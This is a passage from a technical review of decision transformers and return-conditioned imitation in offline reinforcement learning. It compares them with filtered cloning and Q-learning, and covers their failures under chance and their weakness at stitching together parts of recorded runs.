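History seems to matter much less for the walking robots than for Atari. Bhargava and colleagues found no average benefit on D4RL from contexts longer than one step, whereas their Atari scores peaked at 64 steps. Some of the robot datasets also record a learner at many stages, so if history helps by identifying the actor, it should have helped there too. Perhaps the return label already separates the early stages from the late ones.

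Two papers from 2026 are consistent with this account. *DT-JEPA* examined the original model's attention on HalfCheetah's learner history and found it diffuse, with no sharp distinction between relevant and uninformative past steps. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, blocking attention to the older return labels improved robot scores slightly. Removing the labels from the sequence and using only the latest one to rescale the network's output just before it predicts the action improved them much more. The improvement came from a more direct route from the current target to the action, which a plain network already has.

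### A plain network with the same label

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, removed the transformer and kept the conditioning. Their network has two hidden layers of 1,024 units and no attention. Its input is the current state joined to a desired outcome, which is either the average reward over the rest of the run or a goal state to reach. They compared the reward version with the decision transformer, a clone of the best 10 per cent of runs and a clone of everything. Averaged over three walking robots, the scores were:

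| Data | Decision transformer | Plain network with reward label | Clone of the best 10 per cent | Clone of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| One mediocre policy | 61.4 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 56.9 |
| A learner's history | 62.0 | 57.4 | 59.7 | 26.9 |
| Half mediocre, half expert | 100.8 | 100.0 | 104.3 | 71.7 |

The three methods that select for high returns score within five points of one another in every row. As in the 2021 results, they clearly outperform ordinary behavioural cloning only where the data mix good and bad behaviour. The gain on these tasks comes from the selection, and it hardly matters whether the network has attention or whether the selection happens before training or through a label.

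The random data help test the agent reading. They contain some information about how each robot moves and what earns reward, so a learner that had worked out how to earn reward might use them even though no recorded run is worth copying. The decision transformer scored 3.9. CQL, a temporal-difference method, scored 10.1, which is also poor, so the data may be too uninformative for any method. In Key-to-Door, random data were enough because a few of the random runs succeeded.

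Emmons and colleagues found that the transformer was unnecessary but that other design choices mattered a great deal. Larger networks generally did better, plausibly because one network has to store the behaviour for bad targets as well as good ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation, helped on a small set of human demonstrations in a simulated kitchen but hurt on a Hopper dataset.

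The kitchen results are a particularly clear example of inductive bias. Emmons and colleagues trained networks with different widths and dropout settings, and all reached nearly the same error in predicting held-out actions, by the same measure used in training. But when the networks had to act, their returns differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

The choice of label had a still larger effect. In mazes for a four-legged robot, giving the network the goal's location led to an average score of 53.5, against 25.6 when it was given the desired reward. In the kitchen tasks, the scores were 54.0 and 1.0. The recordings and architecture were the same, but the comparison isn't quite even, because someone who supplies a goal must already know which outcomes are rewarded.

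Emmons and colleagues also tested their network on intermediate targets. They used Walker data from two policies, one mediocre and one expert, and swept the target across the range. The achieved return clustered at the two recorded levels. A target of 100 produced about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. They describe the network as "mimicking a subset of the demonstrations" without an explicit filter. This is some of the most direct evidence for selective imitation, though it comes from the plain network. The decision transformer had matched its targets closely on Walker, but its data came from a learner's history, which contains runs of many levels to imitate.

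A later experiment suggests that something similar holds for the decision transformer itself. Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained it on recordings of the four-legged Ant robot, once with ordinary rewards and once with a reward of 1 for the top quarter of runs and 0 for the rest. The binary reward raised the score from 90.2 to 120.6 on data that was half mediocre and half expert, but lowered it from 88.1 to 66.3 on data recorded while an agent was learning. A binary label can separate two policies, and the user no longer has to guess what return to request. When the data contains many levels of skill, however, the label groups fairly good runs with the best.

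### When the label carries information

Bhargava and colleagues separated the architecture from the label more strictly, using a simulated robot arm. They gave the decision transformer a context of one step and compared it with an otherwise identical transformer that had no return label, and with a plain clone. In one task, the arm has to move a can:

| Data for the can task | Transformer without label | Decision transformer | Plain clone |
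|---|---|---|---|
| A learning program at many stages | 48.7 | 92.8 | 64.7 |
| One skilled human | 94.6 | 96.0 | 95.3 |

The figures are percentages of successful attempts, and in the first row only success was rewarded. On the program's mixed data, adding the label raised the transformer's success rate by 44 points, but without the label the transformer did worse than the plain clone. On the human data, every run had the same return, so the network could not use the label to distinguish between runs, and all three methods scored about the same. On a harder task with human data, fitting a square nut onto a peg, the two transformers succeeded in 52 and 53 per cent of attempts and the plain clone in 79 per cent.

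Bhargava and colleagues trained each method on growing shares of the robot data, starting with the best runs. The plain clone peaked at 20 to 40 per cent and then got worse. The decision transformer never got worse as poorer runs were added, as one would expect if the label distinguishes them from the good ones. However, it needed about the best 20 per cent of the data to reach its top score, while CQL needed about 5 per cent.

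"When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?" recommends decision transformers for sparse rewards and low-quality data. When all the reward was moved to the end of each run, the decision transformer averaged 76.6 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 40.8 for conservative Q-learning (CQL) and 38.7 for behavior cloning on all the runs. But cloning every run is a weak baseline when the data mix good and bad runs, and the comparison did not include a clone trained only on the best ones.

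### The 2025 comparison with filtered cloning

In July 2025, Omori and colleagues added a comparison missing from the earlier experiments, whose setup they followed closely. They moved the reward to the end of each run, kept the top 10 per cent of runs, and trained a plain network with two layers of 512 units to copy them. The plain network averaged 78.2 over the nine walking datasets, against 75.4 for the decision transformer, and scored higher on seven of them. It had about half as many parameters and trained about three times as fast.

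They explain the result with a thought experiment much like the success-and-failure case above. If the state contains everything relevant, a decision transformer without return labels should behave like an ordinary behavior clone. When reward is delayed, the return label stays constant until the end, so it only marks which runs were good. Conditioning and filtering should therefore be most alike in this setting, and the theory predicts a tie.

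The published spreads, ±5.9 for the clone and ±6.1 for the decision transformer, are much larger than the 2.8-point lead, but they overstate the uncertainty because each is the average of nine separate spreads, not the error of the overall average. If the spreads measure variation between the five training runs, and the datasets vary independently, the lead has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it is suggestive but could easily be chance. Two equally good methods would also split nine datasets at least as unevenly as seven to two about 18 per cent of the time.

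Most of the lead comes from one dataset, Hopper's learner history, where the filtered clone scored 93.5 and the decision transformer 71.6. Without that dataset, the average lead shrinks to 0.4 points. On the same robot and kind of data, Chen and colleagues found the opposite with ordinary rewards, and Bhargava and colleagues got 82.2 from a decision transformer with delayed rewards. So it is safer to conclude that filtered cloning matches the decision transformer on these tasks than that it beats it.

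The choice of target return may also have favoured the clone. Omori and colleagues used one target per robot regardless of the quality of the data, so on the weaker datasets the decision transformer may have been conditioned on returns that few or no recorded runs had reached. The clone avoided this problem because it was trained on the top tenth of the recorded runs, whatever their returns.

Omori and colleagues ran a second comparison on the robot arm, with data from a learning program and a reward only for success. The decision transformer succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts and the filtered clone in 89 per cent. The transformer had a context of one step, so it had no earlier steps to attend to. The walking tasks used twenty steps, but longer contexts had shown no average benefit on those tasks. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about problems like Atari, where history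 matters. Omori and colleagues close by asking whether the decision transformer is ever preferable, but only for robots that receive raw state measurements.

Omori and colleagues also trained the transformer on only the best runs. If a decision transformer simply picked out the best runs and imitated them, removing the other runs before training should not have hurt its performance. On the robot arm, success rose to 91 per cent, but on the walking tasks the average fell from 75.4 to 72.9. They take this fall as a sign that the decision transformer learns from bad runs as well as good ones.

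The drop is only a little more than one standard error by the same rough calculation, and it varied by dataset. On HalfCheetah's half-expert data, the score fell from 93.7 to 78.2, with a spread of 20 points, while on Hopper's learner history it rose from 71.6 to 82.7. Still, the overall drop is consistent with the Atari results and with the transformer's slow start on small amounts of good data. The plain network scored 78.2 when trained on the same filtered runs, so they contained enough to learn from. A transformer seems to need more examples, and bad runs can supply them as long as the label stops the model from copying them when the user asks for a high return.

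### Where the selection fails

The imitator reading also depends on the model finding the good runs, which it sometimes fails to do. In the medium and large ant mazes that Emmons and colleagues used, cloning all the runs scored 0, while cloning only the successful ones scored between 28 and 42. The decision transformer, conditioned on success, scored between 0 and 1, no better than cloning all the runs without regard to return.

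Emmons and colleagues ran it there with its default settings, and tuning might have helped. Still, one would expect this failure when successes are rare, because a network can greatly lower its training loss by predicting the typical action and gains little more by learning how the action depends on the label. The error bound from Brandfonbrener and colleagues likewise grows as the share of runs that earned the target shrinks. Filtering by hand avoids the problem because it removes the typical runs.

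Bhargava and colleagues found a similar failure with data from a program that had explored without any reward. They later added rewards for walking to the data and varied the target return from 200 to 800. In one typical series, the achieved return stayed between 120 and 132. The models behaved like ordinary behavior-cloning models, though they had only 150 training updates and may not have had time to learn what the return label meant.

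*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that imitating successful runs improves conservatively on the recorded behaviour, provided that success is defined to match the real objective, and that the method becomes too conservative when actions have little influence on success. In the maze, suppose that 80 per cent of runners go left and half of them succeed, while 52 per cent of those who go right succeed. By the reweighting formula, an ideal predictor conditioned on success would go right only 21 per cent of the time, and so would a filtered clone. An agent that chose actions for their return would go right every time.

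"Selective imitator" therefore describes decision transformers well on robot data of mixed quality, where a plain network that copies the best runs earns about the same score. With uniform data or very rare successes, the model still imitates, but not selectively. Atari is the main exception, because the model there depends heavily on its history and learns from runs it isn't supposed to copy. A predictor of many agents would do both, but so might an imitator that needs more data and context to interpret the screen well.

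## Games of chance and returns obtained by luck

The walking robots and Atari games in the earlier comparisons involve very little chance. Repeating the moves of a high-return run earns nearly the same return again, so copying the best runs looks much like pursuing reward. The two differ more when chance plays a larger part, because a bad action is sometimes followed by a good result.

### A safe action and two gambles

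In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built a task with one decision and three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The small gamble wins 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average loss of 2.5. The large gamble sometimes wins, but never exactly 1, and it loses about 5 on average. The players in the recorded data chose at random, so they lost about 2.2 per round on average.

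Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. The reweighting formula multiplies the share of players who took each action by the chance that the action paid 1:

| Action | Share of players | Chance of earning 1 | Product | Ideal predictor's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Small gamble | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Large gamble | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor gambles a third of the time, so its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17. It loses money on average even though the user asked for an amount that one action guarantees. In the maze, by contrast, jumping into the hatch was the only way to earn 9. The predictor does worse if the user asks for the large gamble's winning payout. No other action ever pays that amount, so the predictor takes the large gamble every time and loses about 5 on average.

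Runs in which the small gamble loses are labeled with a return of −6, so the model learns from them only what to do when someone asks for −6. These losses don't make the model less likely to choose the gamble when someone asks for a different return.

More data or a larger network would not help, since the figure of −0.17 already assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Training even penalizes the sensible policy of always playing safe, because a network that did so at a target of 1 would give zero probability to a third of the recorded actions with that label, making its loss infinite. The gambling therefore results from the objective and the data, not from inductive bias.

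This is clearer evidence against interpreting the model as an agent than the earlier experiments were. Their results were consistent with an agent that aims for exactly the requested score, but such an agent would also play safe here, because the safe action earns exactly 1 every time.

The result depends on the software drawing actions at random from the model's probabilities. If it always took the most probable action, it would play safe, but only because of how often the players in this data chose each action. If 60 per cent of the players had taken the small gamble and 20 per cent the safe action, the products would be 0.30 and 0.20, and software that always took the most probable action would gamble every time.

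### Goals that depend on luck

Paster and colleagues also proved which goals an ideal predictor can reach reliably. A goal is a value z of some property I(τ) of a whole trajectory τ, such as its return. They call it *consistently achievable* if a model conditioned on z always produces runs with that value. For a model that receives the full history, and a goal that some recorded runs reached, this holds if and only if, at every step,

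p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, I(τ) = z)

The left side is the probability of the next state given everything that has happened so far. The right side is the same probability among only the recorded runs that went on to reach the goal. If the two are equal, knowing that a run will reach the goal gives no information about how random events will turn out. A return of 1 fails this test because the small gamble wins half the time overall but every time among the runs that earned 1.

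The probability of a run is the product of the player's choices and the environment's responses. Selecting successful runs changes the distribution of both, but the model can copy only the choices. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* notes that imitation "cannot re-create the luck". In a fully predictable environment, selection doesn't change the responses, because the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

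An earlier version of the theorem considered only the latest state and action. Mengjiao Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, so the guarantee now requires the full history. Models without memory still worked well in the experiments.

### Replacing the return with an average

Paster and colleagues propose a remedy, ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations), which removes luck from the label. It has three stages.

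First, a recurrent network sorts the recorded runs into clusters. A second network uses the cluster label to predict the player's actions, and a third uses it to predict the next state. Training adjusts the sorting so that the action predictions get better and the state predictions get worse, by minimising

−β₁ log p(action | state, cluster) + β₂ log p(next state | history, action, cluster)

where β₁ and β₂ set the balance between the two terms. If the clusters separated lucky runs from unlucky ones, the label would help to predict the next state, and the second term penalises that. Putting every run into a single cluster would satisfy the second term, so the first term is needed to keep different kinds of behaviour apart.

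Next, another network estimates the average return in each cluster. Finally, a decision transformer trains as usual, except that each run is labeled with its cluster's average return instead of its own.

In the gambling task, each ideal cluster contains all the runs with a given action. Every run with the small gamble then has the label −2.5, whether it won or lost, and only the safe action has the label 1.

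Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with ordinary return conditioning and with CQL, which estimates average returns directly. The best possible average on each task is 1:

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling score fits the theory. It varied by 0.24 between training runs, which is about how much an average over 100 test rounds would vary around −0.17 by chance alone.

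In Connect Four, the model moves first and can always win with perfect play. Its opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20 per cent chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. A player can therefore try to win quickly by stacking four pieces there. Half of the data came from a player who mostly made optimal moves and half from one who only tried to stack the rightmost column, so some of the recorded wins were due to skill and some to luck.

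The published figures for return conditioning on this task are inconsistent. The main results give 0.80, but the discussion gives a maximum of 0.2, and a plain network with the same labels scored 0.24. A rough calculation supports the higher figure. If stacking wins a fifth of its games and the skilled player wins nearly all, an ideal predictor conditioned on a win stacks about a sixth of the time and has an average return of 0.73. All these figures are well below ESPER's.

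2048 is a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear in random places. In this version, the model earns 1 for creating a tile of value 128, and the data came from a random player and a trained expert. Using all 5 million steps of data instead of 5 per cent of them did not improve return conditioning, but it brought ESPER's results closer to those requested.

A later result makes the 2048 comparison less convincing. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* reports that an ordinary decision transformer trained on the same kind of data scored 0.93, higher than ESPER. Its software always took the most probable action, while the 2022 software evidently sampled actions, since otherwise it would have scored 1 on the gambling task. Taking the most probable action filters out the random player's moves in games that happened to end well. This could explain much of the difference,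 although the expert in the newer data may also have been stronger. The low 2022 score may therefore have been due more to how the software picked actions than to luck in the game.

ESPER's success depends little on architecture. With a plain network in place of the transformer, it scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81 again, and return conditioning still lost money on the gambling task. Both methods use the same policy network and loss, so changing only the labels turns a model that gambles into one that acts, on this task, as a reward-seeking agent would. A model may therefore play safe simply because it was trained with better labels.

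ESPER needs a network that predicts the environment reasonably well, and it trains two networks against each other, which is sensitive to the choice of settings. In the gambling task, versions whose clusters contained information about luck performed worse, as the theorem predicts.

### How much chance is too much

Most environments are less random than a coin toss, so it matters how quickly the guarantee weakens when chance plays only a small role. The first theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, introduced earlier, shows that an ideal predictor falls short of the target by at most ε(1/α + 2)H² on average, for rewards between 0 and 1 and runs of H steps. The theorem assumes that at least a share α of the recorded runs from every starting state earned the target, that each move has its usual effect except with a probability of at most ε, and that the target falls by the reward just received,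 as it does in the decision transformer's test loop. The starting state may be random.

Suppose that one action in a thousand has an unusual effect (ε = 0.001) and that a tenth of the runs earned the target (α = 0.1). The factor in front of H² is then 0.001 × 12 = 0.012. For 10 steps, the bound is 1.2 points out of a possible 10, which is a useful guarantee. For 100 steps, it is 120 points, more than the 100 a run can earn, so it guarantees nothing. The bound exceeds the maximum possible return once runs are longer than about 83 steps.

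If each of a run's 100 steps has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unusual event, about a tenth of all runs contain one. A tenth of the runs also earned the target return. These could be largely the same runs, in which case the model learns almost entirely from accidents. Asking for a rarer return makes this worse, because α, the fraction of runs that earned the target, is smaller, and the same number of accidents can make up more of the selected runs.

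The simulated walking robots run for up to 1,000 steps. With α still at 0.1, the bound guarantees anything at that length only if fewer than about one action in 12,000 has an unusual effect. But this is a worst-case bound, and a model may do much better if these unusual effects barely change the return.

### When no target helps

Three small, single-step games from Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the worst case can occur. The numbers here are for ε = 0.01.

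The simplest game has one action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. A model asked for a return of 1 gets 0.01 on average. No policy could do better, so the shortfall shows only that the user can't rely on getting the requested return.

In another game, a safe action always pays 0.99 and a gamble pays 1 one time in a hundred. If the user asks for 1, the predictor always gambles, because only the gamble ever paid 1, and it earns 0.01 on average. Asking for 0.99 solves the problem, but the user has to know that 0.99 is a dependable return and 1 is not, and can't learn this from the returns alone.

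In the last game, changing the target doesn't help. The good action pays 1 with probability 0.99 and the bad action pays 1 with probability 0.01; otherwise, both pay 0. Only 1 per cent of the recorded players chose the good action, and the rest chose the bad one. With a target of 1, the predictor gives the two actions equal weight (0.01 × 0.99 for the good one and 0.99 × 0.01 for the bad one), so it picks each half the time and averages 0.5. With a target of 0, it almost always picks the bad action. No recorded run earned anything other than 0 or 1, so there is no other target to try, and the predictor's best average is 0.5, well below the 0.99 that the good action would earn.

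The predictor still does far better in this game than the recorded players, who averaged about 0.02. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* describes this conservative improvement, which occurs even when chance affects the outcome. Conditioning can lower performance only if the requested return is a poor guide to the average, like the large gamble's prize in the first task.

An example with 100 actions, from the same work, shows that conditioning on too high a payoff can favour worse actions. One action reliably yields around 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, with payoffs mostly near 0 or near 1. Conditioning on a payoff above 0.8 favours the good action, which passes that threshold 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for a typical alternative. For a threshold of 0.99, the figures are about 1.5 and 6 per cent, so conditioning favours the erratic actions instead.

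In the game where no target helps, the trained model still contains the information needed to find the good action. Dividing an action's probability at a target of 1 by its probability at a target of 0 cancels out how common the action was in the training data. The resulting ratio depends only on how often the action succeeds, apart from a factor shared by all actions. It is about 4,900 for the good action and 0.5 for the bad one, so software that picked the action with the higher ratio would choose correctly every time. An ideal predictor can therefore encode which action has the better consequences without choosing it at any target. *Learning from Failures* (2026) examines a related question, when training that contrasts successes with failures works better than conditioning on success alone.

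### Why the usual benchmarks hid the problem

The 2021 tests could not reveal these failures because they used standard robot tasks and Atari games, which Paster and colleagues describe as deterministic or nearly so.

Their robot results support this. ESPER averaged 64.2 over the nine walking datasets and the ordinary decision transformer 62.7, a small gap given how much the scores varied between training runs. In a deterministic environment, the state predictions are perfect, so the best clustering puts each trajectory in its own cluster. The cluster average is then the trajectory's return, which makes the two methods the same.

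High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in traffic or in conversation, where other people's reactions are uncertain. Hidden information has the same effect as chance, since a driver who can't see around a corner can't predict what will come around it.

### Attempts to deal with chance

Driving was an early practical test. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2023) objected that ESPER depends on predicting the next state, which is hard in traffic. Their system, UNREST, instead trains two networks to predict the return, one with the newest state and one without it. If the two predictions differ greatly, something has just happened that strongly affects the return and was not predictable from the earlier states and actions.

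UNREST divides each run at uncertain moments. In the predictable stretches, it conditions on the reward up to the next uncertain moment. In the uncertain stretches, where luck would mislead the model, it replaces the target with an empty token and imitates the expert driver. This is sensible only if the recorded drivers were good. In a driving simulator, UNREST beat strong alternatives by 5.2 points on familiar scenarios and 6.5 on new ones.

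Work from 2025 and 2026 has not overturned the basic result. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* still cites both 2022 papers as evidence of fundamental limitations, particularly in stochastic environments. Some recent improvements to return conditioning address other problems and could make this one worse. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) conditions on the highest return recorded from each state, to combine good parts of different runs. Its first guarantee is for deterministic environments. In the game with a safe return of 0.99 and a rare return of 1, the highest recorded return is the lucky 1, so this rule would choose the gamble every time.

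Adding a learned value estimate is more promising, because it averages over good and bad luck. Yang and Zhang train a Q function alongside their model. If accurate, it would value the three gambling actions at 1, −2.5 and about −5, and the model would then choose the safe action when given a very high target. But they tested the method on the standard robot tasks, where this advantage hardly shows. The benchmark in *STORI* (2025), which is designed for stochastic environments, would be a better test.

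Opponents are another source of luck. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) applies decision transformers to recorded games in which an adversary's moves affect the reward. A high return in these games may only reflect a weak opponent, and a model that copies the winner's moves could lose badly to a stronger one.

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) address luck directly in *Look Back*, though their reinforcement learning method doesn't condition on returns. They train a model to predict how an observed run would have gone if the player had acted differently but every chance event had turned out the same. The difference in return between the two runs measures the effect of the action. In the gambling task, this method would compare the small gamble with the safe action on the same coin toss. A winning gamble would get no credit, because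 the safe action would also have returned 1, and a losing gamble would count as 7 points worse than the safe action.

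## Combining parts of different recorded runs

Even in a maze with no randomness, the best route may be one that no recorded run followed, although every piece of it appears in some run. *Stitching* means joining such pieces into a better run than any on record. Decision transformers are weak at it, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, calls this their central limitation.

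### Two runs that meet in the middle

A small example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues can be described as a maze with two entrances, A and B. Both lead to a middle square, M, where one turn goes to the exit and the other to a dead end. Reaching the exit earns 1, and any other outcome earns 0. In the recorded runs, runners who start at B walk to M and leave by the exit. Of those who start at A, half go down a useless side passage, and the other half walk to M and turn into the dead end. The best route for a new runner starting at A is through M to the exit, but no recorded runner took that route.

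Temporal-difference learning finds this route. Its most common form for choosing actions, Q-learning, uses the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and α and γ are both 1:

1. A run from B shows that the exit turn at M earns 1 and ends the run, so Q(M, exit turn) becomes 1.
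2. A run from A shows that the wrong turn at M earns nothing, so Q(M, wrong turn) stays at 0.
3. The same run from A shows that walking from A to M earns 0 and leads to M, where the best estimate is now 1. Q(A, walk to M) therefore becomes 0 + 1 = 1.
4. The side passage earns nothing, so its estimate stays at 0.

The program now walks from A to M and out. The stitching happens in the third step, where taking the maximum replaces what the runner from A did next with the best thing anyone did from M. This is valid because the exits from M are the same however a runner got there.

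A return-conditioned predictor has no such step. Every run from A earned 0, so the prediction for a target of 1 is undefined there. With a target of 0, an ideal predictor walks to M half the time. It has earned nothing on the way, so the target is still 0 at M, and it takes the wrong turn. If the user raised the target to 1 at M, a predictor without memory would take the exit, but it would still reach M only half the time. Raising the target fails for a decision transformer, because its context includes the start at A and no run from A earned 1.

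A real network might still act correctly where the formula is undefined. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point that moves around a walled area. In their easier dataset, some runs went upwards from the start, and others crossed from the left side to the goal. The plain network of Emmons and colleagues did almost as well as temporal-difference methods, but the decision transformer failed completely with all six targets the researchers tried. Every recorded run from the start had continued to the top of the area. The decision transformer's input included where its own run began, so it continued to the top as well.

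In the harder dataset, many runs from the start went right instead, and the plain network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by copying the usual behaviour at the start, which happened to lead to a useful place, rather than by following the requested return.

### Shortest paths from random walks

The original decision transformer paper contains an apparent counterexample. In the route-finding task mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 random walks of ten steps over 20 nodes joined by one-way links. Each step gave a reward of −1 until the walker reached the goal. The model's routes were nearly as short as the shortest possible routes, and 15.8 per cent of them were not part of any recorded walk.

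Much of this comes from how many routes the walks cover. A random walker chooses each step regardless of where it came from, so any route of up to ten steps will eventually appear in full. If each possible link exists with a probability of 0.1, which is one reading of the published setup, a node has about two ways out. The 10,000 recorded steps give roughly 500 visits per node. A walker at the start of a particular three-step route would follow it about one time in eight, so the route would appear about 60 times, minus a few because some visits come too near the end of a walk. The walker would follow a particular eight-step route about one time in 256, and few visits would leave enough steps to complete it. The routes missing from the data are therefore mostly long ones. More walks would supply them, but a dataset of any size would still lack the route from A to the exit.

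To combine runs, the software also picks a new target at every node from the network's return forecasts, weighted towards high returns, instead of only subtracting rewards from the old target. If a slow route crosses a node from which another walk reached the goal in two steps, the software can set the new target to two steps.

In the maze with two entrances, choosing a new target at M would give a target of 1 and get the runner out. Choosing a new target at A would not help, because every recorded return there is 0 and the side passage looks as good as the walk to M. Q-learning carries the value of M back to A, but picking the largest recorded return at each square does not.

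Choosing the return anew also works only if the network predicts imperfectly. Its predictions depend partly on the earlier return tokens, and in a recorded walk that reaches the goal, each return is exactly one higher than the last. An ideal predictor would therefore add one to the last return and give every other value a probability of zero. Reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero, so the software could not switch to a better return. Chen and colleagues did not test the two ingredients separately, and they did not choose returns this way in their other experiments.

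### When the good runs are too rare

Stitching also reduces the data needed when good runs could appear on record. In the earlier two-room game, an ideal predictor favors the rich room only if the target return exceeds H/2, the most the poor room can give in a game of H steps. Recorded players stay in the rich room with a probability of only 0.1 at each step, so the chance of a run with such a high return is at most 0.5 × 0.1^(H/2). The predictor and filtered cloning both need these rare runs. The number of recorded runs needed to see one grows as 10^(H/2), which is about 100,000 for a game of 10 steps, ten billion for 20 steps and 10²⁰ for 40 steps.

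Q-learning needs only a run in which the player stays in the rich room for one step, which happens in about one run in twenty. That step earns 1 and leads back to the same room, so Q-learning can reuse it to estimate the value of a long stay. With γ = 0.9, repeated updates raise the estimate for always staying to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, compared with 5 in the poor room, where staying earns half as much.

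Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw the same problem in a test with the moving point. The reward was 1 for each step in the goal and −1 for each step in a larger ring around it, and the recorded behaviour was a random walk that drifted towards one corner. A walk that reached the goal usually lost more reward in the ring than it gained in the goal. The return-conditioned methods never learned to achieve a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, they did well, though not as well as the best temporal-difference method.

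### States and goals never seen together

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, point out that researchers use "stitching" for several abilities. One is finding rare but better routes, which the random walks and the two rooms require. Another is improving on the recorded policy several times. They study a third, connecting states that no recorded run connects, as in the maze with two entrances.

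They treat stitching as a problem of generalisation. Most of their models receive a goal instead of a return. Each training example consists of a state, the action taken there, and, as the goal, a state reached later in the same run. Whoever uses the trained model chooses the goal. Stitching then means reaching a goal from a state when both appeared in the training runs, but never in the same run.

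Suppose that several policies produced the data, with each run following a single policy h throughout. The training pairs have the distribution

Σ p(h) p_h(s) p_h(g | s), summed over h

where p_h(s) is how often policy h visits state s and p_h(g | s) is how often it later reaches g. Now suppose someone clones all the runs together, without labels for who produced them. At M, the clone sometimes turns as the runners from A did and sometimes as those from B did. Ghugare and colleagues use an older theorem to show that it visits each state as often, overall, as the recorded policies did. But it sometimes gets from A to the exit, and they never did. The pairs it produces therefore have a different distribution, and the drop in success from the first set of pairs to the second measures how badly a method stitches.

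More data from the same policies can't supply the missing pairs, because those pairs have zero probability. If only one policy had produced the data, as with the random walks, the two distributions would be identical and there would be nothing to stitch in this sense.

Ghugare and colleagues found that the standard maze datasets were a poor test because most of the test pairs already appeared in the training data. The plain network's good score in the ant mazes when given the goal's location is therefore weak evidence of stitching. They recorded new data in the same mazes, using a moving point and the four-legged ant. Each recording policy travelled between random places in its own region, so that its location did not reveal its direction. The regions overlapped slightly, and the tests required journeys from one region to another. In a separate task with returns, two recording policies each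 fetched a different key for 1 point, and the target return in the test was 2.

Both the decision transformer and the plain network struggled with the unseen journeys. On the point mazes, ten times as much data hardly improved the decision transformer, and extra layers had no effect. The basic version was as small as the original robot models, so the result doesn't show how a far larger one would perform.

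The remedy that Ghugare and colleagues propose changes the training data. They first group similar states with a standard clustering method. During training, they leave half of the examples alone. In the other half, they replace the goal as follows:

1. Take a recorded example, such as the move from A with M as the goal.
2. Pick another recorded state from the same group as that goal. This might be M as a runner from B passed through it.
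3. Choose a random later state from that second run, such as the exit.
4. Train the network to make the original move when the new state is the goal.

The network now has an example of walking from A to M to reach the exit. The change improved both kinds of model on five of the six state-based tasks. On the four image-based tasks, it improved the plain network on all four and the decision transformer on three. The largest gain across all ten tasks was a factor of 2.5. The method depends on a sensible measure of which states are similar, which is hard to find for images, and each replacement joins only two runs.

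### Same data, same loss, different outcomes

The training loss covers only recorded examples, so a network's output for an unseen pair can change from right to wrong without changing the loss. In the maze with two entrances, the network's inductive bias therefore determines what the model does at A with a target of 1. The objective and the data don't constrain that output, whereas in the gambling task they forced the ideal predictor to gamble a third of the time.

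Ghugare and colleagues trained ten decision transformers on the same data with the same loss, varying only the random seed. The environment had five states and two moves, up and right. They tested whether each model could get from state 1 to state 4, a start-goal pair absent from the training data. Three models succeeded and seven failed.

The three successful models had learned to go up from state 1, whatever the goal. The other seven had learned to go right from any state when the goal was state 4. Both rules fitted the recorded runs. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct move from state 1 depended on the goal, all ten models failed. In a slightly larger world, all ten models succeeded before a similar change and none did after it.

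Successful stitching is therefore poor evidence that a model pursues a goal, since the decisive move in the three models that reached state 4 did not depend on the goal. A model can also predict the recorded runs very well and still fail to stitch. All the recorded runners from A who reached M took the wrong turn, so a model that recognises the run as one of theirs should predict another wrong turn. Getting better at recognising the recorded actor may therefore make a decision transformer less able to switch to a better ending from another actor's run.

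Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, also write that the lack of stitching "can be understood through the inductive biases of the model". Temporal-difference learning assumes that the future depends on the present state and action, whereas cloning does not. They tried to give a clone a similar bias by also training the network to predict its internal description of a later state from its description of the current one. The later state came from the same run, a random number of steps ahead. This training makes the network's descriptions of places that lead to one another more similar. If its descriptions of the exit and M are similar, then a request to go from A to the exit resembles a request to go from A to M, which the data do cover.

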